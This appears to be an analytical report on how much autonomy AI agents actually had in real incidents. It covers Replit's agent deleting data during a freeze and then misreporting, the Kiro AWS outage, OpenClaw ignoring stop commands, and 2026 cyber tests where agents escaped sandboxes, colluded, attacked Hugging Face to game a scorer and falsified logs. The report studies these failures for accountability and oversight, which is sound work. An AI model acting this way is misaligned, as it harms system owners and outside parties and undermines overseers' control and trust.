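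Anthropic compared METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours (at 50% reliability) with Claude Code's longest turns, which last about 42 minutes. It argued that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, but warned that the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The warning seems more convincing than the argument, because a model that finishes a five-hour human task in twenty minutes will have short turns even if nobody limits its autonomy. The fall in interventions among Anthropic's staff is slightly better evidence that models could handle more autonomy, because Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period. But it shows only that the staff could safely intervene less than they used to, not how much further they could safely reduce their interventions.

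Naam instead compares the benchmark with real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He made this adjustment himself, and he is arguing against forecasts of rapid AI progress. Still, a large gap between benchmark and in-house results wouldn't be surprising, since benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. Like the benchmark, the in-house figures measure success, so they can't replace a record of who was involved in a run.

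### What a log can't show

Most of the figures above come from companies studying their own products. These companies have the best data, and sometimes the only data, but they also choose what to publish. Anthropic used Claude to classify the behaviour of Claude, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting most of the underlying conversations. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Even METR, an independent evaluator, had to get OpenAI's approval before it published its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

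Even a complete and accurate log shows only that somebody pressed a button, not whether they checked what they were approving. The approval times in the worked example help a little, mainly by showing when someone probably didn't check. Nobody can read a long script in one second, so a one-second approval is good evidence that the person didn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence, because the engineer may have spent the three minutes before approving the release reading the code or doing something else. A fast approval can also be sensible. The emails to guests B and C had the same text as the one to guest A, so the engineer may have needed only a glance. Each refund was for a different amount, so a glance was less likely to be enough.

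*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* asks for evidence that approvals are genuine: approval times, how often people edit or reject proposals, and a quality check on a sample of reviews. It also recommends inserting faulty proposals to see whether reviewers notice them, and blocking those proposals before they take effect. Anthropic's trial with paid testers was a test of this kind.

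Tests with planted errors are the best available evidence of whether a reviewer pays attention, but they measure the reviewer's general habits rather than attention to a particular request. If the engineer catches nine out of ten planted errors, an investigator can say that the engineer usually reads the requests, but can only guess whether they read the one for guest B's refund.

Logs can also make an agent look more autonomous than it was. An engineer who watches every step without intervening leaves no trace in the logs, and Anthropic notes that a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see.

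Runs with several agents are even harder to measure. Suppose the engineer approves a plan, and the booking agent gives three sub-agents twenty emails each to send. By the end, each sub-agent has taken twenty actions since the last human input, for a total of sixty across the run. One could also argue that the sub-agents never received human input, because their instructions came from another agent. An investigator has to choose one way of counting and report which one they used.

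The order of events may also be uncertain. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that incident reports have to deal with systems that run in parallel, delays, inconsistent clocks and conflicting data. If an engineer approves an email at 14:41:03 and a sub-agent sends it two seconds later, but the sub-agent's clock is five seconds slow, the email could be logged as sent at 14:41:00 and look unapproved. If the clock is fast, an email sent just before the approval could look as if it was sent afterwards.

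## Why does the autonomy in force matter for explaining an incident?

Suppose the hotel group's coding agent repairs the booking website, but its fix charges some guests twice. This could happen in two ways with the same model, task and faulty line of code. In one, the engineer reads the code for ten minutes, misses the fault and approves the release. In the other, a manager has let the agent release small fixes by itself overnight, and nobody sees the code until guests complain in the morning.

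An investigator who looked only at the model would report in both cases that the agent produced code that charges guests twice. That may be all a developer needs to improve the model, but it doesn't explain how the mistake reached the guests, which depends on the agent's effective autonomy when it released the code.

The remedies differ too. Adding an approval step would be sensible after the overnight release, but it would achieve little after the reviewed release, which already had one. The engineer probably needed an automatic test that books a room and counts the charges, or a shorter change to read.

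The people answerable also differ between the two versions. An engineer who read the code has to explain why they missed the fault, though they have a good excuse if no reasonable reviewer would have spotted it. If the engineer was asleep, the manager who allowed unsupervised releases has to explain instead. The model's developer is about equally answerable in both versions.

An approval that nobody reads is a third possibility, and it shows why an investigator needs both the settings and what people did.

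| | The engineer reads the code and approves it | The engineer approves it unread | The agent releases it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings in force | Approval required | Approval required | No approval required |
| Effective autonomy | Low | High | High |
| How the fault got through | The review missed it | The engineer didn't use the chance to review | Nobody had a chance to review |
| Likely repair | Better tests, shorter changes | Fewer and clearer requests, or an automatic check | An approval step, or an automatic check |
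| Who has to answer, besides the developer | The engineer, or whoever gave them an unreadable change | The engineer, or whoever sent them too many requests | The manager |

Bahidika (2026) proposes in *Agentic Accountability* that responsibility should follow control. In one of the paper's scenarios, a coding agent that can trigger releases introduces a subtle bug that causes an outage. Bahidika holds the developer responsible for the limits of the model's reasoning, the deployer for allowing releases without an approval step, and the engineering team for relying on the agent beyond what it could safely do. If somebody had read and approved the release, much of the deployer's share would presumably pass to that person. The principle is an ethical proposal, and courts may divide the blame differently.

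Mistakes can also pass review in practice. David Loker of the code-review company CodeRabbit told Fortune (2026) about AI-written code that looked valid but rested on false assumptions about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review but would have taken down the live database.

Amazon has described an outage in which the agent did even less. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the company's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including one that blocked checkout and account access for six hours. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes. Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". If so, the agent only gave advice, and stricter approval settings for it would not have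 prevented the outage. Correcting the wiki would have helped, and the extra reviews by senior engineers that Amazon introduced might have too.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* draws a similar conclusion from public incidents, which is that the same model can fail differently on the same task depending on how much it does between points of human involvement. But the incidents it compares involve different products and tasks, not one agent run under different settings, so the argument still rests mostly on reasoning about causes.

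Effective autonomy is rarely the whole explanation for an incident. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, treats an incident as the result of a chain of causes, including design choices that make an agent prone to failure and outside conditions that trigger the failure. Effective autonomy is one cause in such a chain, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete.

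### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, the entrepreneur and investor Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build a prototype business application, which used a database of business contacts. According to Huang, Lemkin set limits for the agent and wrote the important ones in capital letters. The work went well enough for eight days, although his trust was fading. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives.

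By then, Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions and had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent's intended autonomy over the live database was therefore low at most, even if it had been higher earlier in the week.

The agent's effective autonomy was high at the time of the deletion, because nothing made it wait before running destructive commands on the live system. Lemkin found out after the commands had finished.

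The gap seems to have arisen because the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still change live data. It is less clear why the model disregarded the instruction. Lemkin complained that it "deleted our production database without permission". In its message to him, the agent also admitted that a freeze was in effect: "I deleted the entire database without permission during an active code and action freeze."

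That message is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model can write a plausible confession without reliable access to what led it to act. The same agent had also invented about four thousand user records and wrongly told Lemkin that the deleted data was unrecoverable. The message does suggest that the freeze was still in the text the model was working from, which would make it less likely that the agent had forgotten the instruction. But Lemkin may have reminded it of the freeze just before it wrote the message.

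Lemkin had withdrawn the autonomy of Replit's coding agent before the deletion by declaring a clear freeze, but the software did not enforce it. If a report recorded only that the agent builds software with few interruptions, "high autonomy" would be correct for the moment of the deletion, but readers would not learn that Lemkin had already withdrawn this autonomy. He would seem to have accepted a known risk, and the obvious advice would be to give such agents clearer limits rather than to make the software enforce a freeze.

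*The Agent Incident Registry* keeps this information. Its entry mentions both the freeze and the repeated instructions.

Autonomy explains less about the invented records and the false claim that the data was lost. An approval step could have stopped the agent from adding the fake users, but not from misinforming Lemkin. Inventing records and making false claims are failures of the model's honesty or accuracy, and they would matter even in an agent that only gave advice.

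### Kiro and the AWS outage

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026, the Financial Times linked it to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Amazon disputed the story, and the dispute is partly about autonomy.

Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to an AWS system in mid-December 2025, according to a newspaper account summarised by GeekWire. They said engineers had let the agent Kiro make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem without intervening. The employee knew of two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

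Amazon responded in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem. It also called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

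The competing accounts of the December outage agree that service was interrupted and that an AI tool was in use at the time. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon called the tool's involvement a "coincidence". It said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected" and that this made the outage "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

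Kiro's intended autonomy over a live environment was apparently low. AWS told CRN that users configure what Kiro can do and that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action" (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* adds that two people had to approve changes to live systems and that Kiro bypassed this requirement, but it presents the disputed press account as fact.

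If the senior employee is right, Kiro's effective autonomy was high when it deleted the environment. Amazon's statements don't contradict the employee on this point. They describe Kiro's default and the engineer's permissions, but leave open whether Kiro asked first and whether anybody answered.

An overly broad role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but it doesn't fully explain the gap between intended and effective autonomy. The engineer may have approved the deletion, with or without reading the request, or may have told Kiro in advance to run such commands without asking. Or the engineer may have approved it properly, but with a role that let the change go ahead without a second person's approval. Each case would need a different fix. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

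Kiro also shows that a product's usual mode can be hard to identify. Its documentation describes two modes that give the agent the same capabilities and differ only in how the user reviews its work. In the default mode, Autopilot, the agent edits files and makes design decisions without approval at each step, according to Kiro's *Autopilot*. But according to Kiro's *Privacy and security*, commands need approval by default in both modes, unless the user has put them on a list of trusted commands. A lone asterisk on that list approves every command in advance.

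AWS's phrase "before taking any action" is therefore too broad for the product as documented in mid-2026, because it fits commands but not most file edits. That documentation dates from months after the outage, so it can't establish which settings applied in December. Calling Kiro an agent that asks first in an incident report would imply that somebody approved the deletion, while saying it ran on Autopilot would imply that nobody did. Neither inference is safe without a record of the session.

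Amazon's fix is similarly ambiguous. The company introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague has to approve each change, the rule reduces an agent's autonomy. If the colleague only approves who gets access, the rule limits permission, and an agent that inherits the access could still act alone.

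Both sides have reasons to prefer their version. Amazon sells Kiro, so a misconfigured role would embarrass the company less than an agent that deletes things unsupervised. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much they saw firsthand.

### OpenClaw and the stop commands

In 2026, Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email so it could help sort her messages. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't take action until I tell you to" (quoted in Huang), so its intended autonomy over deletions was low.

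The agent began deleting messages in bulk. Yue sent several stop commands from her phone, but the deletions continued until she ended the program's process by hand. During that time, the agent acted without her consent and she had no effective veto, so its autonomy had gone from low to high on the OECD's scale.

Two failures produced the gap between intended and effective autonomy. Huang says the deletions began because the agent's memory system dropped Yue's instruction. This doesn't explain why the agent kept going after each stop command, which was too recent to have been dropped. Perhaps the agent read incoming messages only between batches of work, but this is a guess.

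Yue was able to stop the agent by ending its process, but not by sending it messages from her phone. The agent's effective autonomy therefore depended partly on which controls she had within reach, and no product description would include that.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes this case among its examples, but describes how much an agent completes between points of user involvement as "a property fixed at deployment". That description doesn't fit this case well, because the amount OpenClaw completed between those points changed in the middle of a run, although Yue hadn't changed anything.

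If a report had listed OpenClaw simply as an agent that manages email by itself, readers would have assumed that Yue had delegated the deletions. If it had listed the agent as one that makes suggestions, they might have assumed that she had accepted them. Neither label would show that she was supervising the agent. She noticed the problem as it happened and responded, so advice to watch agents more closely would not have helped her. A stop command that the program executes without going through the model would have helped, as would storing her original limit as an enforced rule.

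### Can approved steps lead to an unapproved outcome?

Huang thinks investigators of such incidents should ask at what level the agent had authorisation and whether the harm arose at that level, instead of asking, as they usually do, who gave the agent too much authority. People authorise *tasks* in ordinary language, such as "build me a database", while software controls *operations*, such as individual commands. The harm lies in the *outcome*, which nobody authorises directly.

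This is a serious problem for the argument from effective autonomy, because an investigator who checked the autonomy in force at each action would find nothing wrong. As in the earlier example of the guests' details, a person can judge every request carefully and still not see where the steps lead. Bahidika calls this problem "tier laundering", in which actions that each belong in a low-risk tier combine into something that belongs in a high-risk one.

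The three incidents, however, don't illustrate the problem especially well. Huang writes that the Replit agent's steps were individually plausible and that no single action triggered a hard stop. The second claim seems right, but deleting live records during a freeze isn't plausible even as a single step, and anyone who understood a request to do so would have refused it. The agent caused the harm through one forbidden operation rather than a long series of approved ones.

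The objection explains more about the Kiro incident. According to Huang, Amazon's engineers authorised Kiro to help with coding, but nobody authorised it to judge that deleting and recreating a live environment was the right repair. Suppose an engineer did see and approve a request to do this. Recreating an environment can be a routine way to clear a fault, so the engineer might have expected it to take minutes rather than cause a 13-hour outage. In that case, the approval step worked as designed but did not include a forecast of the consequences.

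The difference between operations and outcomes matters somewhat for OpenClaw, because losing one email is trivial and losing a large part of an inbox isn't. But Yue had forbidden the first deletion as well as the last, and her limit was at the right level. Huang acknowledges that Yue's request, unlike Lemkin's, specified an outcome, and that the agent's memory lost it.

Huang's proposed remedies are more persuasive than the choice of examples. One, from Google DeepMind's framework *Intelligent AI Delegation*, is to assign a task only if software can verify the outcome. For example, if a program had compared the number of records before and after each change and undone any large unexplained drop, the deletion could have been only a brief inconvenience for Lemkin. Another is to have users approve a description of the desired result before the agent writes any code.

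Not every task allows this. "Sort out my inbox" has no outcome that a program can easily check. Huang accepts that most open-ended use of agents is therefore closer to granting a licence than to delegating a task. Granting a licence raises the question of who is responsible for a result that nobody specified. A strict ban on such licences would also prohibit much of what people want agents for.

The objection shows that assessing autonomy one action at a time is too narrow, but autonomy still matters. If a person judges each step but the agent alone decides what the steps will accomplish together, the agent has little autonomy over the operations and a lot over the outcome. An investigator can ask about both, which in Kiro's case would mean asking whether anyone approved the deletion and, if so, what they had been told about how long the service would be down.

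### Was permission the real cause?

Amazon's phrase "not an AI autonomy issue" implies a different objection. If the engineer's role had been narrower, Kiro couldn't have deleted the environment, no matter how little anyone supervised it. With a role that broad, a person could also have deleted it by hand, which is why Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

Excessive permission also looks like a cause of the other two incidents. Replit's agent couldn't have deleted records with read-only access to the live database, and OpenClaw couldn't have deleted emails with read-only access to the inbox.

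Each deletion happened because the agent was able to delete things and nobody who recognised the danger was in a position to stop it. Removing either condition would have prevented the harm, so it makes little sense to ask whether permission or autonomy was *the* cause. *The Agent Incident Registry* similarly attributes agent failures to a combination of the model's behaviour, credentials, tool access and delegated authority.

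It is more useful to ask whether permission or autonomy departed from what people had intended. By Amazon's account, permission did in the Kiro case, because the role was broader than expected. If the press account is also right, autonomy may have departed from the company's intentions as well.

The agent's autonomy mainly explains the Replit incident. There is no sign that its access to the database changed on the ninth day. It had presumably been able to delete records all week, and an agent building an application on a database needs to change data at some point. The freeze was new, and the agent did not follow it. Similarly, Yue knowingly gave OpenClaw access to her inbox, probably so that it could carry out the deletions once she had agreed to them. The agent used that access without waiting for her agreement.

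Permission matters more when the aim is to prevent the next incident. An approval step depends on somebody's attention, which was unreliable in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. An agent that lacks the credential for an action can't take it, even when everyone is distracted. Replit could have made a freeze remove the agent's write access until the user lifted the freeze. Yue could have given the agent read-only access at first and widened it after reading the suggestions.

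Restricting permissions only works up to a point, though. An agent that repairs a live service must be able to change it, and a role narrow enough to prevent every harmful change may also prevent the repair. Someone or something must therefore judge whether a permitted action is a good idea. In the press account, Kiro made that judgement. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but the engineer would have had to choose to do so, and we don't know whether one would have.

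The two explanations also draw attention to different people: "user error" to the engineer or whoever configured the role, and autonomy to whoever decided that Kiro could work on a live system unsupervised. That might be the same engineer, a manager or a team with a general policy.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest recording, for each tool call, whether the agent was acting with a particular user's permissions or under its own identity, which would help to separate these explanations. An agent can acquire a permission that nobody decided to give it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that Kiro inherited its elevated access from the engineer. Somebody may have given the engineer that role for good reasons, expecting a person to use it. Kiro's documentation warns that the agent may be able to use AWS credentials stored on a developer's computer, and recommends using temporary credentials,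 or removing credentials when the work doesn't need them.

Management may also share responsibility. Engadget reports that Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and tracked adoption closely. Huang instead describes a requirement that engineers use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Neither account proves that the target contributed to the outage. But if the engineer was under pressure to use Kiro and had a role that someone else had configured too broadly, calling the outage "user error" leaves out two decisions that other people made.

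## What do the 2026 incidents with agents under test add?

In the Replit, Kiro and OpenClaw cases, much depended on whether a person had agreed to a particular action. Agents under test are not expected to ask. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, a company lets many copies of it work for hours or days without anyone approving their commands. The company relies on a sandbox that contains only practice targets to prevent harm. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents in such tests had broken into real organisations' systems.

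The 2026 incidents show that intended autonomy can vary by place, in addition to the action, tool, component and moment in the booking-website example. The testers intended these agents to have high autonomy inside the sandbox and none outside it. An agent that attacked its practice target without asking did what the testers wanted, but nobody had delegated the same attack on a real company's server. The agents never had an approval step to skip, and the gap between their intended and effective autonomy depended on where they acted.

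### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The larger incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a specified security flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, each agent worked in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but could fetch software packages through an internal service that many agents shared. OpenAI switched off the filters its products use to block dangerous cyber work, to measure the models' full abilities. The tests also ran without the products' usual system prompts or Codex's reviewer agent.

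The boundary and the monitoring were therefore the main forms of supervision. OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reached the internet | An internal team noticed some disallowed access and messages between agents |
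| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run exchanged messages through the shared service | After an alert, responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue |
| 4–6 July | Their activity knocked the service offline | After a second alert, responders found that agents had taken control of the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Agents in new runs reached the internet and set up another message board | OpenAI had cleared the tests to restart |
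| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Other runs continued | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | After a third alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

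The June alert matters for judging how unsupervised the agents were, because someone with the power to stop that run knew that agents were using the service in a way nobody had planned. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't then know about the message board or grasp its significance. Formally, the agents did not have complete freedom, because a person could have vetoed the run. In practice, the person who considered a veto judged the activity tolerable, and those who might have judged differently lacked the information.

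Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, carried out a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them used the message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product.

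The attackers were a small minority of all the agents launched, but most agents never found the message board. Of the 533 that were active on it while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. This percentage is a better guide than the share of all agents to what such agents do when the opportunity arises, at least for these models in this test.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. ExploitGym includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them. The agents did not think that attacking Hugging Face was part of the exercise. One agent's reasoning reads: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks rarely changed what an agent did next. A search of roughly 1,300 transcripts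 found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

Some agents asked each other for permission. One agent could email a dataset's owner, and it asked on the message board for consent or a veto before doing so. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the plan. This worked like an approval step, but no person took part, so the agents were no less autonomous.

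The independent investigation has limits that matter for questions about supervision. OpenAI set the period it covered, could redact non-public information, and placed the effectiveness of its safeguards and its own response outside the agreed scope. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the account of the alerts. The investigators spent six days on site, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that its descriptions of the attack may be too charitable.

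Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified the recorded output of tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, apparently always as small tests of a technique for deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different records. Either way, anyone who measures autonomy from an agent's log now has to ask whether the agent could write to it.

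### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of these runs was in April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, knew this. Each model was looking for a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machines, and the instructions did not limit where it could search. The testers presumably saw no need for limits because they believed there was nothing else to find.

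The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then talked itself into believing that the registry was simulated. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company whose credentials the agent obtained.
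- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The first and last cases show why an agent's beliefs should be considered separately from its autonomy. Claude Opus 4.7 and the research model had the same freedom from human involvement when they realised where they were, but one carried on and the other stopped. Their beliefs and training explain that difference. The outcome depended entirely on the model because no one was supervising it.

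The total of 141,006 runs covers every run in which a model could have obtained internet access, and most of those probably never led it to a real organisation. Six runs out of that total is therefore not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, points out that the first incident went unnoticed for about three months and doubts that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it.

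| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers believed | Agents couldn't reach the internet or one another | Agents couldn't reach the internet |
| Why they were wrong | Agents got around the controls | The connection was open by mistake |
| What the agents' reasoning shows | They often recognised that the attack was out of scope | They mostly took real systems for part of the exercise, at least at first |
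| Scale | About 700 agents working together | Six separate runs |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time from first break-in to discovery of the company's own role | Nine days | About three months |

Anthropic made a similar comparison in July, calling its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. The comparison is fair about the open connection, but it understates the models' part. Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account and then register with the package registry. Anthropic says this fell short of ideal behaviour whatever the model believed. By 31 August, the company had changed its diagnosis. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live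 Systems* quotes Anthropic as blaming a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, "motivated reasoning, and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

### Did autonomy rise, or did the environment widen?

Pustozerova and colleagues write that the agents in both cases "exceeded their intended operational boundaries". That could mean the agents became more autonomous during the run, or that they used the same autonomy in more places.

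One argument is that the agents' autonomy didn't change when they crossed the boundary, because people were no more or less involved than before. Nobody was approving an agent's commands either before or after it reached a real company's server, and the number of actions since the last human input would have kept rising at the same rate. The agent could reach more systems, which is closer to a change in permission. This argument fits Anthropic's runs especially well, because the connection was open from the start and the models didn't have to get past any barrier to use it.

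But a sandbox is a real constraint. By closing off the internet, OpenAI's staff had decided in advance which systems the agents could touch, and software enforced that decision. Agents that got around it chose for themselves which systems to touch. They also became harder to stop. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, so the work could continue after the first agent's run had ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left over from the earlier attack and used it to regain control of the shared service. Humans lost real control because ending a single run no longer stopped the work it had started.

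For individual actions, it seems better to describe effective autonomy in both incidents as unchanged, since it was high throughout. The intended level was high inside the sandbox and dropped to zero at its edge, so a gap opened there without any rise in effective autonomy. For OpenAI's test as a whole, though, describing effective autonomy as having risen captures people's loss of control over where the agents worked and, in part, over when the work would end. A step-by-step account would miss that loss.

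A third incident shows that an agent can exceed its authorisation even when testers are right about what it can reach. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute found no real-world harm from the actions, and the model hadn't escaped its sandbox (eSecurity Planet).

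How the incidents are described affects how testers try to fix the problem. If the environment is at fault, the testers should check every connection and close the ones they don't need. That would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents. It might not have been enough for OpenAI, which rebuilt the shared service after the July outage. Agents got past the new controls within two days.

Clearer instructions might help as a second layer of protection. In the Replit case, the user gave the agent a clear limit, but no software enforced it. Anthropic relied on a technical barrier that turned out to be missing, and it had given the model no written limit as a backup. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had specified which systems were in scope. But OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they spent days looking for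 ways around those instructions.

Neither description explains why the agents tried to leave. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the internal model for probing systems outside its task, and that this behaviour became more common over one of its training runs. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with Codex's normal software and system prompt. If that result holds up, the stripped-down test setup left out software or instructions that restrain the agents, as well as the filters OpenAI needed to remove.

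### What the companies changed in supervision

OpenAI shut down the workloads using the internal model's family by 23 July, apart from one version that it found and stopped on 29 July. It then added separate layers of network controls and barred high-risk tests from direct or indirect internet access. It also expanded a system in which another model reads the agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff. Before the incident, OpenAI had used this kind of monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents. The company says the current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in.

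That may be true, but people had already received an alert in June and let the test continue. OpenAI's new default is more promising. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, they needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also developing tools that would stop a test automatically when nobody responds.

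Whether pausing an agent after an hour is fast enough depends on the incident. OpenAI's agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first foothold at Hugging Face to administrator-level access across several of its systems, so a pause after one hour could have prevented most of the damage. The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded was online for only about an hour before the registry removed it, so a monitor would have had to react earlier, perhaps when the agent started trying to buy a phone number.

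Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August pending manual review or better monitoring tools. The tests have resumed with extra controls, including a classifier that monitors models in real time. These measures give people more chances to intervene, but they don't restore human approval of individual steps, which would be impractical in tests of this size.

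The count of incidents has since risen to four. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four happened in environments built by the same outside partner, and treats them as a problem in the supply chain for tests rather than four separate model failures. Anthropic now requires such partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The shared partner explains why the same mistake recurred, but not why Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

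Anthropic's reassessment in September was less comforting about the models. Its pre-release checks hadn't revealed "misalignment of this severity". The company has since added a test that recreates the situation, with a misconfigured environment and a task with no legitimate solution, to see whether a model stays within bounds when nobody is there to stop it. It says the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release.

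## What do collections of incidents show about autonomy and harm?

A single incident can show how an agent's autonomy contributed to one harm, but not whether more autonomous agents do more harm in general. Two groups of researchers have each collected hundreds of incidents and recorded the level of autonomy in every one. In one collection, the share of harmful events rises steeply with autonomy, but the researchers who compiled it warn that this does not show that autonomy causes the harm.

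### The Agent Incident Registry

Divyanshu Kumar and four colleagues at the software company Anaconda compiled *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events from 2022 to early September 2026. They searched 17 types of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. They kept a record only if it had a working link to a source and a quotation establishing what happened, which excluded another 52 leads.

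One curator decided the labels for each record, and a second person checked them all. The checker could see the existing labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people labeling independently would agree.

The autonomy label is the highest level of independent action that the agent showed in the event, whatever its marketing promised. There are four levels:

- **Assistant:** the agent acts only while responding to a user. The example is EchoLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A specially written email could make Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Copilot fetched the email automatically, but only during a conversation that the user had started.
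- **Approval-gated copilot:** a person must explicitly confirm a consequential action or a connection to a tool.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the agent takes several consequential steps alone, within a task that a user gave it. Replit's agent is the example.
- **Fully autonomous:** the agent keeps working without a person checking its actions first. The example is the Remoteli bot, which ran continuously, monitored incoming text, and chose and published its own posts.

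Kumar and colleagues separately label whether anyone suffered a real consequence. EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer, even though the paper describing it has "real-world" in its title.

### Why the rising shares don't show an effect of autonomy

Kumar and colleagues base their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system (such as one built on a language model) took the action itself. Someone suffered harm in 81 of them, or 24%. The share was 8% for assistants, 8% for approval-gated copilots, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones.

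These figures, in which full autonomy seems to make an agent almost seven times as harmful, depend heavily on how the events became public. Some records describe events in the field, either real attacks or failures without an attacker. The others come from researchers who found a weakness and reported or demonstrated it, usually without hurting anyone. The results are very different when the two groups are analyzed separately.

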